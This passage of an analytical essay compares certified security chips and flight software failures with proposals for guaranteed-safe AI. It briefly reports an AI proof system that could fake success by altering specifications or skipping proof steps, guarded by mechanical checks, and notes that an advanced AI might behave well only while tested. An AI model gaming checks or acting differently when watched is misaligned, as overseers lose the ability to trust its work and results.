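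Proofs also depend on the tools used to produce them. Cryspen's tool, hax, translates Rust programs into the language F* before anyone proves anything about them, so a translation error can lead to a valid proof about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives five deliberately constructed examples in which insecure code passes its tests and is translated without a warning. These are evidence that such errors can go undetected, but not that libcrux contains them.

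Engineers can reduce this dependence by proving properties of the instructions that the processor runs, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did, so that they no longer have to trust the compiler. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library that AI models wrote entirely in such low-level code, has proofs that its results are correct and its running time is constant. These proofs still rely on a model of each type of processor. If a real chip takes longer to process some numbers than the model allows, or emits a different signal when processing them, the key can leak even though the theorem is true.

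Cost used to be the main objection to proofs about code, but that objection is becoming weaker. Given the specifications and a set of trusted definitions, the system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* completed the proofs for one existing library in 11.4 hours for $467 in recorded fees. The proofs did not cover the versions that use special processor instructions for speed. To stop the AI from producing false successes, for example by altering the specification or dropping a step it was supposed to prove, the system's designers added eight mechanical checks, including one that protects the files the AI must not change.

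A certification laboratory that received the proofs along with the source code could run similar checks, rerunning the proofs with every module turned on and listing each statement the checker had accepted without proof. This would have exposed the errors in libcrux's ML-KEM proofs without a new attack or much knowledge of cryptography. The evaluators could then spend more of their three months on the specification and its assumptions, including whether a 32-bit mask hides a nonce and how many primes a chip can produce.

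## Failures in flight software certified at the highest safety level

Aviation provides better evidence than certified chips do about how certified software goes wrong. After a serious failure, government investigators take the equipment apart and publish what they find. Explanations of the chip failures involve a lot of guesswork, because the laboratories' reports are confidential and the vendors' code is secret. Aviation failures also usually involve no attacker, so nobody has to estimate how much skill an attack would take.

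DO-178C sorts flight software into five levels by the harm its failure could cause, from Level A, the strictest, to Level E, for software that has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more checks, and more of those checks must be done by people independent of the developers.

The public reports and directives on the three cases below do not give the software's level. In two of the cases, regulators warned of loss of control or structural damage, which is the kind of harm Level A is meant to prevent, so Level A is a reasonable guess for those two.

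### The Boeing 777 and the sensor that had already failed

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when its instruments indicated that it was flying too slowly and too fast at the same time. The nose pitched up and the aircraft climbed from about 36,500 feet to more than 41,000. Its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, which set off the stall warning. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, flew back by hand and landed safely.

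Australian investigators explain the cause in ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007). The false data came from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion for the flight computers and the autopilot. It had six accelerometers, so that it could ignore a broken one and continue working. The failure developed as follows:

1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most broken accelerometers of this type give a reading of zero, but this one could still produce high readings. The software stopped using it.
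2. The unit restarted, as it did whenever somebody switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on. A maintenance computer had a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. The part of the program that chose sensors for the flight controls therefore no longer treated accelerometer 5 as broken.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed during the climb. The software excluded it and let accelerometer 5 back in.
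4. The unit sent the false accelerations to the flight computer and the autopilot, marked as valid.

The aircraft's groundspeed and position, which the unit also calculated from accelerometer data, remained correct throughout. The investigators concluded that the unit still had good data and that the problem arose when it processed the accelerations for output.

The error was in every version of the software up to and including the seventh, which this aircraft was using. In version 3, other functions happened to suppress its effect. The manufacturer revised those functions in version 4, released in December 1998, to make the unit easier to repair, and the revision exposed the error again. An engineer who checked only the revised functions could easily have missed the danger, because the error was in older code.

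### Why testing missed it

The manufacturers had tested the software before certification, but no test reproduced the whole sequence of a first accelerometer failing with a high reading, a restart, and then a second large failure. The combination was rare. A search of the manufacturer's records found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had sent false data.

The designers could have foreseen each event in the sequence. They had included spare accelerometers because they expected some to fail, and aircraft electronics are routinely restarted. The manufacturer tested version 8, which corrected the error, by making several components fail and then switching the power off and on, and it could have run the same test on the earlier versions.

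The airline did not have to replace the damaged unit. By the day of the flight, one of its processors and one of its gyroscopes had also failed, and the maintenance computer was logging an internal fault. Boeing told the investigators that operators decided whether to remove a unit in this condition "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". This policy made sense if the software could be relied on to ignore broken parts, but it also left years in which an error in that software could affect a flight.

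Boeing provided a checklist for unreliable airspeed for its other aircraft but had not given this crew one, because the unit's design was supposed to prevent such a malfunction. The flight computer kept the upset from being worse by comparing the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limiting extreme values. Boeing had nearly removed this protection because analysis and testing during development had indicated that the main unit could not produce such values.

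Under the three-question test, this failure is clearly not a scope exclusion, because choosing which sensors to trust was one of the certified software's functions. Whether the software broke a requirement is less clear. According to the ATSB, certification depended on tests against the original design requirements, and the testing requirements did not include these conditions, which suggests a specification gap. But the ATSB also says the fault-detection software was meant to ensure that only data from working sensors reached the outputs. The software failed to do this when it went back to a sensor it had already rejected, regardless of the test requirements. The failure is therefore better classified as an evaluation weakness, probably caused by the incomplete test requirements.

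### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US investigators' account, which the independent website NTSB Reports copied from the public record in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

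In a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue used flight data to attribute the upset to the second of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll it. According to the French investigators' preliminary notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down, probably while control was switching between ELACs, for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

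Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) reports that Airbus had found a recent ELAC software release to be susceptible to single event upsets, in which one energetic particle hits a chip and flips a stored bit. The chip is usually undamaged, so it can be difficult to prove afterwards that a particle was responsible.

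Airbus said only that a "significant number" of aircraft might be affected. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* gives the manufacturer's figure as about 6,000, of which fewer than 100 still needed modification when the article appeared. On the day of the announcement, the European regulator issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify every ELAC with the suspect version, L104, before the aircraft's next flight. Airlines could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The approved replacement was an earlier version, L103+. The US Federal Aviation Administration imposed a similar requirement, which it published as a rule in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

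In July 2026, the European regulator, EASA, replaced its emergency directive with *Flight Controls* (2026), which also allows later approved versions of the ELAC. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could stress the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear. It calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The US investigators likewise call a concern about the software's design a possible factor, and their investigation was still open in August 2026.

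The pitch-down and the injuries are therefore established, while the ELAC's role is a preliminary assessment and radiation is a suspected trigger. A regulator has good reason to act before investigators are sure if requiring a software change can prevent a possible structural failure, so the recall does not prove that the suspicion is right.

If radiation did corrupt the data, the most likely explanation is an evaluation weakness. A contributor to a system safety mailing list points out in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that both regulators have long required protection against such corruption. Published guidance recommends several methods, such as storing three copies of critical data so that the computer can detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. The contributor believes that version L104 introduced the vulnerability. If so, Airbus and the regulators approved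 a change that weakened a required protection. The investigators could still find a different cause, which could change this classification.

### The Boeing 787 and the 248-day counter

In 2015 Boeing discovered in laboratory tests that a 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if it was left on for 248 days. The Federal Aviation Administration described the fault in a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Each main generator has a control unit whose software contains a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. If all four main units had started at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together, even in flight, and the crew could lose control of the aircraft.

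The directive does not give the size of the counter, but the usual explanation is that it was a signed 32-bit number counting hundredths of a second. A signed number uses one bit to show whether it is positive or negative, which leaves 31 bits for its size. The counter therefore overflows after

2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days.

The close match makes this explanation very likely, though the regulator has not confirmed it. When this type of counter passes its largest positive number, it typically jumps to a large negative one, which the rest of the program may not be designed to handle. Also using the sign bit for counting would only have doubled the time to 497 days, but a signed 64-bit counter would have lasted nearly three billion years.

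Until Boeing had a permanent fix, airlines had to switch off each aircraft's power at least once every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months to install new software in the control units. Neither directive mentions a case of the fault occurring in flight.

A tester can find such a fault by setting the counter close to its limit and waiting a few seconds, rather than running a control unit for eight months. An attempt at a machine-checked proof that the counter never overflows would also have failed, as with the message counter in hpke-rs, unless the developers had explicitly assumed a maximum running time.

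The generator control software was part of the certified aircraft, so the failure was again probably within the scope of certification. Boeing could have argued otherwise if its instructions had already told airlines to switch off the power regularly, but the regulator would then have had little reason to impose the 120-day limit. The public documents don't show whether the specification required the units to run indefinitely. If it did, the software violated that requirement and the evaluators missed it. A gap in the specification seems slightly more likely, because developers can easily forget to specify how long a device must run without a restart.

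### How the pattern compares with the security failures

Scope exclusion explains the IBM 4758 case well but none of these three, because a regulator certifies the whole aircraft and the manufacturer cannot leave out the flight computers as IBM left out its banking software. Assumptions still caused some of the same trouble, because they can keep a dangerous situation out of the tests even when the equipment is inside the certified boundary. The 777's designers assumed that the motion unit could not send extreme false values, and the 787's may have assumed that somebody would switch off the power within eight months.

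The 777 and 787 cases also resemble ROCA in that the missing tests were simple. Restarting a unit with a broken sensor, setting a counter near its limit and dividing some RSA keys by 11 are all easy to do, but testers would have had to think of these checks with little help from a list of requirements.

Software changes played a larger part in the aviation cases than in the security ones. EUCLEAK persisted because evaluators probably reused old conclusions about unchanged code. On the 777, a revision removed the functions' accidental protection against an old error, and a revision is also suspected of causing the A320's problem. A reviewer who concentrates on changes, as the laboratory did for the M7892 chip in 2017, could miss a flaw like EUCLEAK in unchanged code.

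The absence of an attacker matters most for rare flaws. The 777 upset required two accelerometers to fail, the first in an unusual way, with a restart in between. If that happens by chance only once in many years of flying, its rarity gives passengers some protection. An attacker who could cause the same events would not have to wait. Clayton and Bond's attack on the IBM 4758 also relied on a sequence of commands that no bank would normally issue, but they could issue it whenever they had access to the device.

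Spare equipment also protects better against random failures than against errors common to every unit. The 777's separate backup unit made the upset less severe, but the 787's four control units could fail together because they all had the same counter. Similarly, buying cards from several manufacturers would not have protected Infineon's customers if all the cards used the same faulty library.

Failures in flight software are also much easier to notice than failures in security chips. Passengers and crew know when an aircraft pitches up or down without warning, and the flight recorder preserves data for investigators. A chip with weak RSA keys still encrypts and signs correctly, and its owner may never learn that somebody has copied the key. Years of service without a reported failure are therefore much better evidence for flight software than for a security chip, although even a long record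 may not include the sequence of events that exposes an error.

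## What happens to certificates after a flaw is found

A Common Criteria certificate describes one version of a product on one date, and it doesn't change when someone later finds a flaw. Its value to a buyer therefore also depends on how quickly the vendor reports the flaw, how easily others can trace it to the products that contain it, and how soon a laboratory evaluates a repaired version. With ROCA, this took most of a year. During that time, BSI renewed the certificate of a chip that came with the faulty library.

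### The ROCA timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | The Masaryk researchers tell Infineon about the flaw |
| 15 May 2017 | Date of Infineon's manual for a newer library, version 2.07.003 |
| 20 June 2017 | EU countries receive an Austrian incident memo |
| Around 1 September 2017 | Estonia learns that its identity cards have the flaw |
| 5 September 2017 | BSI renews the M7892 certificate with the faulty library, version 1.02.013 |
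| 16 October 2017 | The researchers announce the flaw |
| 3 November 2017 | Estonia blocks the weak keys |
| 9 January 2018 | BSI certifies the M7892 with version 2.07.003 as an alternative |

The researchers gave Infineon eight months before they went public. A vendor is supposed to use that time to repair the product and warn customers before attackers learn of the flaw. Infineon seems to have had a newer library early on, since BSI (2018) lists a manual for it from May 2017, though the company may have started work on it for other reasons. Customers could not get that library as part of a certified M7892 until January 2018.

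Estonia had much less time. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the government received the information only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with their cards. About 750,000 cards had weak keys. On 3 November the government blocked the digital certificates that tie those keys to their owners. (These are unrelated to Common Criteria certificates.) Owners kept their cards and updated them online or at a government office, and the update replaced the RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys.

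Estonia's repair was sensible, because ROCA affected only RSA and replacing every card would have taken far longer. But it probably moved Estonians onto the Infineon code in which Roche later found EUCLEAK. They were still better off, because an attacker needs the card itself to exploit EUCLEAK.

### Why the Austrian memo did not alert Estonia

EU countries exchange incident reports under eIDAS, the European regulation on electronic identification and signatures. The memo of 20 June came from an Austrian e-health provider whose cards had the flaw. It went to every member state more than two months before Estonia understood it had the same problem.

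Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed what an Estonian official could have worked out from it. The memo identified two vulnerable smartcard products, both versions of CardOS, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected the generation of RSA signature keys. It named the company that had built the cards but not Infineon, and Estonia did not use those cards. To get from the memo to the Estonian card, an official would have had to take these steps:

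1. Find the Common Criteria certificates of the two CardOS products.
2. See which chips those certificates refer to. Both chips are versions of Infineon's M7892.
3. Notice that the chips' certificates list an optional RSA library, version 1.02.013, and conclude that this library is the weak one.
4. Find every other chip certified with the same library, then every card built on any of those chips.

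The last step is the most likely to go wrong. Someone who searched only for cards built on the M7892 would have found more than a hundred certificates but missed the Estonian card's, because that card used a different Infineon chip with the same library.

All the necessary documents were public, so in principle Estonia could have found out in June. But it would have needed someone who knew how certified products fit together and already suspected that the memo concerned them. Janovsky and colleagues concede that such a search is much easier for people who know the answer. Estonia could have checked in seconds with the discoverers' tool for testing keys, but they did not release it until October.

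Infineon was in a far better position to trace the flaw because it knew which of its chips included the library and which companies bought them. Outsiders don't know what it told those companies. A chip maker often has no contact with the people who use the finished cards. A warning may therefore have to pass through a card maker before it reaches a government, and each company in the chain has some reason to delay it.

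ROCA's entry in the public CVE database was not much help either. When first published, it gave the exact version of the library but mentioned only Trusted Platform Modules, and most of the products it listed were laptops, so the owner of a vulnerable smartcard could have read it and wrongly concluded that the card was unaffected.

### The certificate of 5 September 2017

BSI renewed the M7892 certificate within days of Estonia learning about the flaw. The product's full name on the certificate includes RSA library 1.02.013, so at first sight BSI appears to have certified a library that its maker knew was broken.

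The public documents suggest a less damning explanation. BSI does not mention ROCA or RSA key generation in its 2017 report. In the cryptography chapter it announces a table of functions and their strength, but no table follows, and readers have to consult Infineon's security target instead. The only hint is BSI's unexplained statement that the laboratory had concentrated partly on "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality".

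Judging by later reports, the "adjustments" were probably the removal of RSA key generation with the faulty library. By November 2020, BSI's certificate covered RSA key generation only with the newer library, although customers could still order the old one. BSI does not list this restriction among the changes since the previous certificate, of January 2018. It describes the January 2018 product as identical to the one of September 2017, except for the additional library and its manual. If both lists are complete, the September 2017 certificate already excluded key generation with the faulty library.

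Infineon had time to make such a change. The revision history in *Security Target Lite M7892 B11 Recertification* (Rudakov, 2017) dates the first version to 15 February and the final one to 2 August. The company also issued a new manual for the faulty library on 20 June and new security guidelines on 28 June.

If this reconstruction is right, the certificate was accurate but easy to misread. A card maker saw the same library with the same grade, EAL6+, as in 2015. The card maker had to compare security targets or rely on a warning from Infineon to learn that the certificate no longer covered the library's key generation. The manual may have contained such a warning, but Infineon shares the manual only with customers.

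BSI had a good reason to keep quiet in September, because a public explanation would have told attackers where to look before most owners could replace their keys. That reason no longer applied by January 2018, three months after the announcement, but BSI still listed the newer library as a second option in its list of changes, without advising anyone to prefer it.

sec-certs matches the September 2017 certificate to ROCA automatically, because the library version is the same. For most buyers the match is useful, since a chip with that library can generate weak keys whatever the certificate excludes. But an analyst who counted it as a failure of the 2017 evaluation would probably be wrong.

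### What the later certificates covered

| Certificate | Libraries a customer could order | RSA key generation covered with | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 1.02.013 | 1.02.013 | |
| September 2017 | 1.02.013 | Probably none | Unexplained "adjustments" to cryptographic functions |
| January 2018 | 1.02.013 or 2.07.003 | Probably 2.07.003 only | |
| November 2020 | 1.02.013 or 2.07.003 | 2.07.003 only | Encryption with 4096-bit RSA keys removed; shortest elliptic-curve keys excluded for 1.02.013 |
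| November 2024 | 1.02.013, 2.07.003 or 2.09.002 | 2.09.002 only | Elliptic-curve signatures excluded for 1.02.013 |

Infineon continued to offer the library with the ROCA flaw for at least seven years after learning about it. ROCA doesn't affect cards that use the library but never generate RSA keys, or that load keys made elsewhere. Removing the library from the certificate altogether would have left the makers of these cards without a certified chip underneath their products, and they would have had to pay for new evaluations even though the flaw didn't affect them.

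But every exclusion makes the certificate harder to use correctly. In 2015 a card maker could call any function of the library and stay within what BSI had certified. By 2024 it had to know which of three versions it was using and which operations the certificate still covered for that version. The Athena card shows how easily a card maker can get this wrong.

### How BSI handled EUCLEAK

Roche published EUCLEAK in early September 2024. On 7 November, BSI (2024) issued a new certificate for the M7892 after a re-evaluation that focused on updated manuals and "scope reduction". The new certificate no longer covers ECDSA signatures made with library 1.02.013, though it still covers ECDSA key generation with that library.

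That combination is odd for a buyer. EUCLEAK is the most likely reason for the exclusion, because the leaky inversion happens during signing and not during key generation.

The certificate still covers signatures made with version 2.07.003. If Roche is right that all of Infineon's earlier versions had the flaw, this version has it too, and certifying it makes sense only if the revised manual tells card makers how to protect the operation. Infineon updated that manual in August 2024 but does not publish it.

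BSI also withdrew its coverage of RSA key generation with version 2.07.003, the library that had replaced the one with the ROCA flaw. It lists the restriction without giving a reason. Computing an RSA private key requires inverting the public exponent modulo a secret number, so Infineon may have been worried about the same leaky inversion, but this is a guess.

Unless renewed, the new certificate expired on 25 November 2025, the same date as the one from 2020. TÜV Informationstechnik carried out this evaluation too. It already knew the chip, so it could work quickly and finished on 31 October, less than two months after the disclosure. But buyers again had no second laboratory's opinion on the repair.

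If a card signs with library version 1.02.013, its maker can no longer rely on the chip's certificate for that function and must either change to a newer library and recertify the card or have its own laboratory assess the signing code. TÜV added a supplement to the technical report that other laboratories use for such composite evaluations. The M7892 is one of the 19 chip models in Roche's count, so many card makers faced the same decision.

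### Tracing one flaw through dependent certificates

Janovsky and colleagues measured how far a flaw in one component can spread. Their software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to one of those 16. Searching the official portal for the affected library's version number returned only 32 results, and searching for its name returned three.

They repeated the exercise for three other flaws.

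| Flaw | Certificates found by the discoverers or a text search | What sec-certs found |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 32 | 16 linked directly, 119 that refer to them |
| TPM-Fail | 1 | 6 with a vulnerable firmware version |
| Minerva | 2 | 32 that refer to vulnerable firmware |
| Titan | 11 | 15 more that refer to the vulnerable library |

The 119 certificates cover products that may have the flaw and need to be checked. One certificate may mention another for comparison or because it replaces an older version, and the software does not distinguish these mentions from those that mean a card contains the chip. Even a card that contains the vulnerable chip may never use the faulty function. The software can also miss products whose documents don't mention the component. An automatic search starting from the memo would not have reached the Estonian card's certificate.

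The list from sec-certs is too long, but it is still better than searching by hand. The Titan researchers spent between half a day and a day looking for similar products manually, while the search with sec-certs took 15 minutes. A certification body could produce a more accurate list, because it can read the confidential reports that record exactly which component is in which product.

A card's certificate doesn't automatically change when its chip's certificate does. Buyers also can't tell whether an archived certificate expired or the vendor gave it up because of an unfixable flaw. Janovsky and colleagues suggest that certification bodies explain why each certificate ended and run a service for checking whether a product's certificate has been revoked, similar to the checks web browsers can make on websites' digital certificates.

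Publicly known flaws seem to have little to do with certificates ending early. Among products other than smartcards, the team found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which is too short to have been planned. Only two of those products had an entry in the vulnerability database.

### Patching or staying certified

When a vendor repairs a flaw, the new version of the product has no certificate. Customers who must use certified products then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that nobody has evaluated. The repaired version is usually the more secure choice, but procurement rules may lead them to use the certified one.

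The wait can be long, as it was for the Infineon library. Infineon's *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite* (2017), revised to include the newer library, is dated 10 November. The laboratory finished its evaluation on 27 December and BSI signed on 9 January 2018, which is fast for EAL6+. But by then almost eight months had passed since the date of the library's manual, and card makers still had to build the library into their products and get those evaluated too.

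Some security measures also make repairs harder. Rudakov describes the Flash Loader, which puts a customer's software on the M7892. Customers have to lock it permanently before the card reaches its owner. This prevents an attacker from loading malicious software, but it also prevents the vendor from delivering a patch through the loader. A card maker that wants to repair cards in use has to build its own update mechanism and protect that as well.

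For small changes there is a shortcut. The vendor describes the change in an impact analysis report, and if the certification body agrees that it is minor, it issues a maintenance update instead of requiring a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues looked for products that had acquired a known vulnerability between certification and a maintenance update. They read all 25 updates they found and were troubled by three patterns:

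- In one update, the vendor had not removed a vulnerable feature but had changed the manual so that the feature, which was off by default, would stay off.
- Another update fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several vendors argued that the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in the confidential impact analysis.

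Changing the manual can be reasonable if no customer needs the feature. It is also the cheapest option for the vendor, and it makes the customer responsible for avoiding the flaw. The argument about scope may also be correct in each case, as it was for the IBM 4758. But when the reasoning is secret, buyers can't check whether the argument is sound or just suits the vendor. Janovsky and colleagues want certification bodies to publish the impact analyses and list every vulnerability that the vendor considered.

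The 25 updates show that a recent maintenance update doesn't prove the vendor has fixed the known flaws. The sample is small and excludes smartcards, so it can't be used to estimate how often vendors of certified chips handle flaws badly.

### What the European scheme requires

BSI's older certificates already required their holders to report vulnerabilities to BSI "immediately", whether the developer or somebody else had found them. But BSI's 2017 report contains no matching duty to warn the makers of cards that depend on the chip.

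The European Union has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, under Implementing Regulation 2024/482. It has applied since February 2025, and certificates from the national schemes remain valid until they expire. The regulation gives the certificate holder, usually the vendor, more detailed duties:

- **Receiving reports.** The holder must publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and must analyse the effect of those it learns about.
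- **Telling the certification body.** If a vulnerability is likely to affect the product's conformity with its certificate, the holder must send an analysis without undue delay, including an estimate of how difficult the attack is.
- **Telling dependent vendors.** If the vulnerability affects composite products, the holder must inform the holders of the certificates that depend on its own.
- **Repair.** The holder must propose a remedy. The certification body then reviews the certificate and can confirm it, withdraw it, or replace it with one of different scope. It can also suspend the certificate in the meantime.
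- **Publication.** When a certificate is withdrawn, the holder must register publicly known and repaired vulnerabilities in a public database.

National authorities must also share relevant information with one another and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The duty to inform dependent vendors would have mattered most in 2017. Infineon held the certificates for all the chips with the faulty library, so it would have had to warn the maker of Estonia's cards directly. Nobody would have needed to trace the library from an Austrian memo. The exchange between authorities would have given Estonia another way to learn of the flaw.

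The scheme does less about the other problems. People can disagree about what "without undue delay" requires, especially when a vendor wants to finish a repair before telling many customers who might leak the news. The impact analysis goes to the certification body, not to the public. A certification body may still respond to a flaw as BSI did, by issuing a certificate with the same grade but a narrower scope, which a buyer who looks only at the grade will not notice.

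## What the record implies for safety guarantees about AI

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their systems by having experts try to make them misbehave, then correcting the problems they find. Some researchers doubt that testing will ever be enough for the most powerful systems, and want developers to guarantee safety mathematically before anyone uses them. Certified chips are a useful comparison. A chip's job is much smaller and easier to describe than an AI system's, yet some chips with the strictest certificates still leaked their secret keys.

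### The proposals

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people are willing to accept
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct

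One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that somebody could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. The verifier would show that the risk from each requested sequence is below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. An advanced system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

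"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0, for no quantitative assurance, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, at which the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. A Common Criteria laboratory's penetration tests would probably rank at level 1 or 2.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that programs carry proofs that they obey certain rules, and that powerful computers, drones and DNA machines operate only with such a proof. They argue that even a superintelligent system couldn't get round these rules, because it can't prove a falsehood. They expect that the programs in use will generally not be neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, because networks depend on huge quantities of learned numbers and are too messy inside to prove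 much about. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached.

Tegmark gives a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program analyzes a network that has learned to add, and writes the network's method in Python. A proof then shows that the Python code adds correctly for all numbers, including those not in the network's training data. Tegmark also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs that lack them.

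### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. The leading models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

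A new director set out a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems depend. HACMS, a US military research programme, is an encouraging precedent. According to Ammann, its verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood testers' attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

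A firewall is a good choice because engineers can describe its job in rules about which messages to let through. But it moves the programme closer to the problems of certified chips and further from the question of what an AI agent may do in the world. Ammann still hopes to reach energy systems and medical devices later. Progress on the harder question of AI agents looks slow elsewhere too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct".

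### How far the three explanations carry over

The explanations for flaws in certified products each have a rough counterpart in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues.

| Explanation for a certified product's flaw | Counterpart in the AI proposal | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Something missing from the world model | Partial, because the omission may be accidental |
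| Specification gap | Something missing from the safety specification | Close, but the AI problem is much harder |
| Evaluation weakness | A mistake by the verifier | Loose, because checking a proof takes little judgement |

A proof doesn't cover effects that the world model leaves out, just as the IBM 4758's validation didn't cover its banking software. But IBM chose what the validation would cover and published those limits, so a careful buyer could see what was missing. The people who build a world model may not know what they left out, and may also be wrong about what they included. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, so a developer couldn't excuse an omission as IBM did. The Boeing 777 is a better comparison, because its engineers had wrongly concluded from analysis and testing that the motion unit couldn't send extreme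 false values.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model, and they give a simple formula. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system makes one decision a second, the guaranteed probability of success falls to about 37% after a million decisions, or less than twelve days. To keep it at 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. The true probability may be much higher than this minimum, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and no proof about the AI system can do that.

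The specification gap is the lesson that applies most directly to AI, but the AI problem is harder. A limit on lost randomness would have ruled out ROCA, but no single requirement could rule out harm from an AI system. An AI system that plans well may also find unintended ways to meet a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. ROCA is arguably a mild human example, since Infineon's engineers probably gained speed by giving up randomness, which the written requirements apparently didn't mention.

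Even simple-looking specifications can have gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. A thief who has copied the key from a YubiKey has valid credentials, so a computer that let the thief in would meet that specification.

The verifier has the least in common with an evaluation laboratory. An evaluator has to judge where a chip might be weak, while a proof checker only has to confirm that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. Deadlines and clients don't affect its result. People can still leave it switched off, as Cryspen apparently did for parts of libcrux. The verifiers that researchers use on neural networks are also much more complicated than a proof checker.

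### The sceptics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols well enough to prove what an AI system will do there. One of its examples is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used PropCheck to verify that the rover's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a broken transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed some 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

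He thinks the threats that worry people most are even harder to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

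One commenter on the essay objects that Dickson has replaced a modest proposal with an impossible one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and a program could do this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a body. The objection is fair, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose the broader version too, and a list protects only against pathogens that someone has thought to include.

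The chip failures support a version of Dickson's argument that doesn't depend on simulation. A key generator is a small program with a purpose that can be stated in one sentence, yet Infineon's requirements seem to have left out the property that mattered. Harm is a far less precise idea than an unpredictable prime, and people disagree about which cases count. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read such beliefs from a neural network, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

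One missing requirement can't prove that good specifications are impossible. People writing an AI specification might work harder and publish more than Infineon did. But if they also missed a requirement, the proof would still succeed, as it would have for Infineon's keys.

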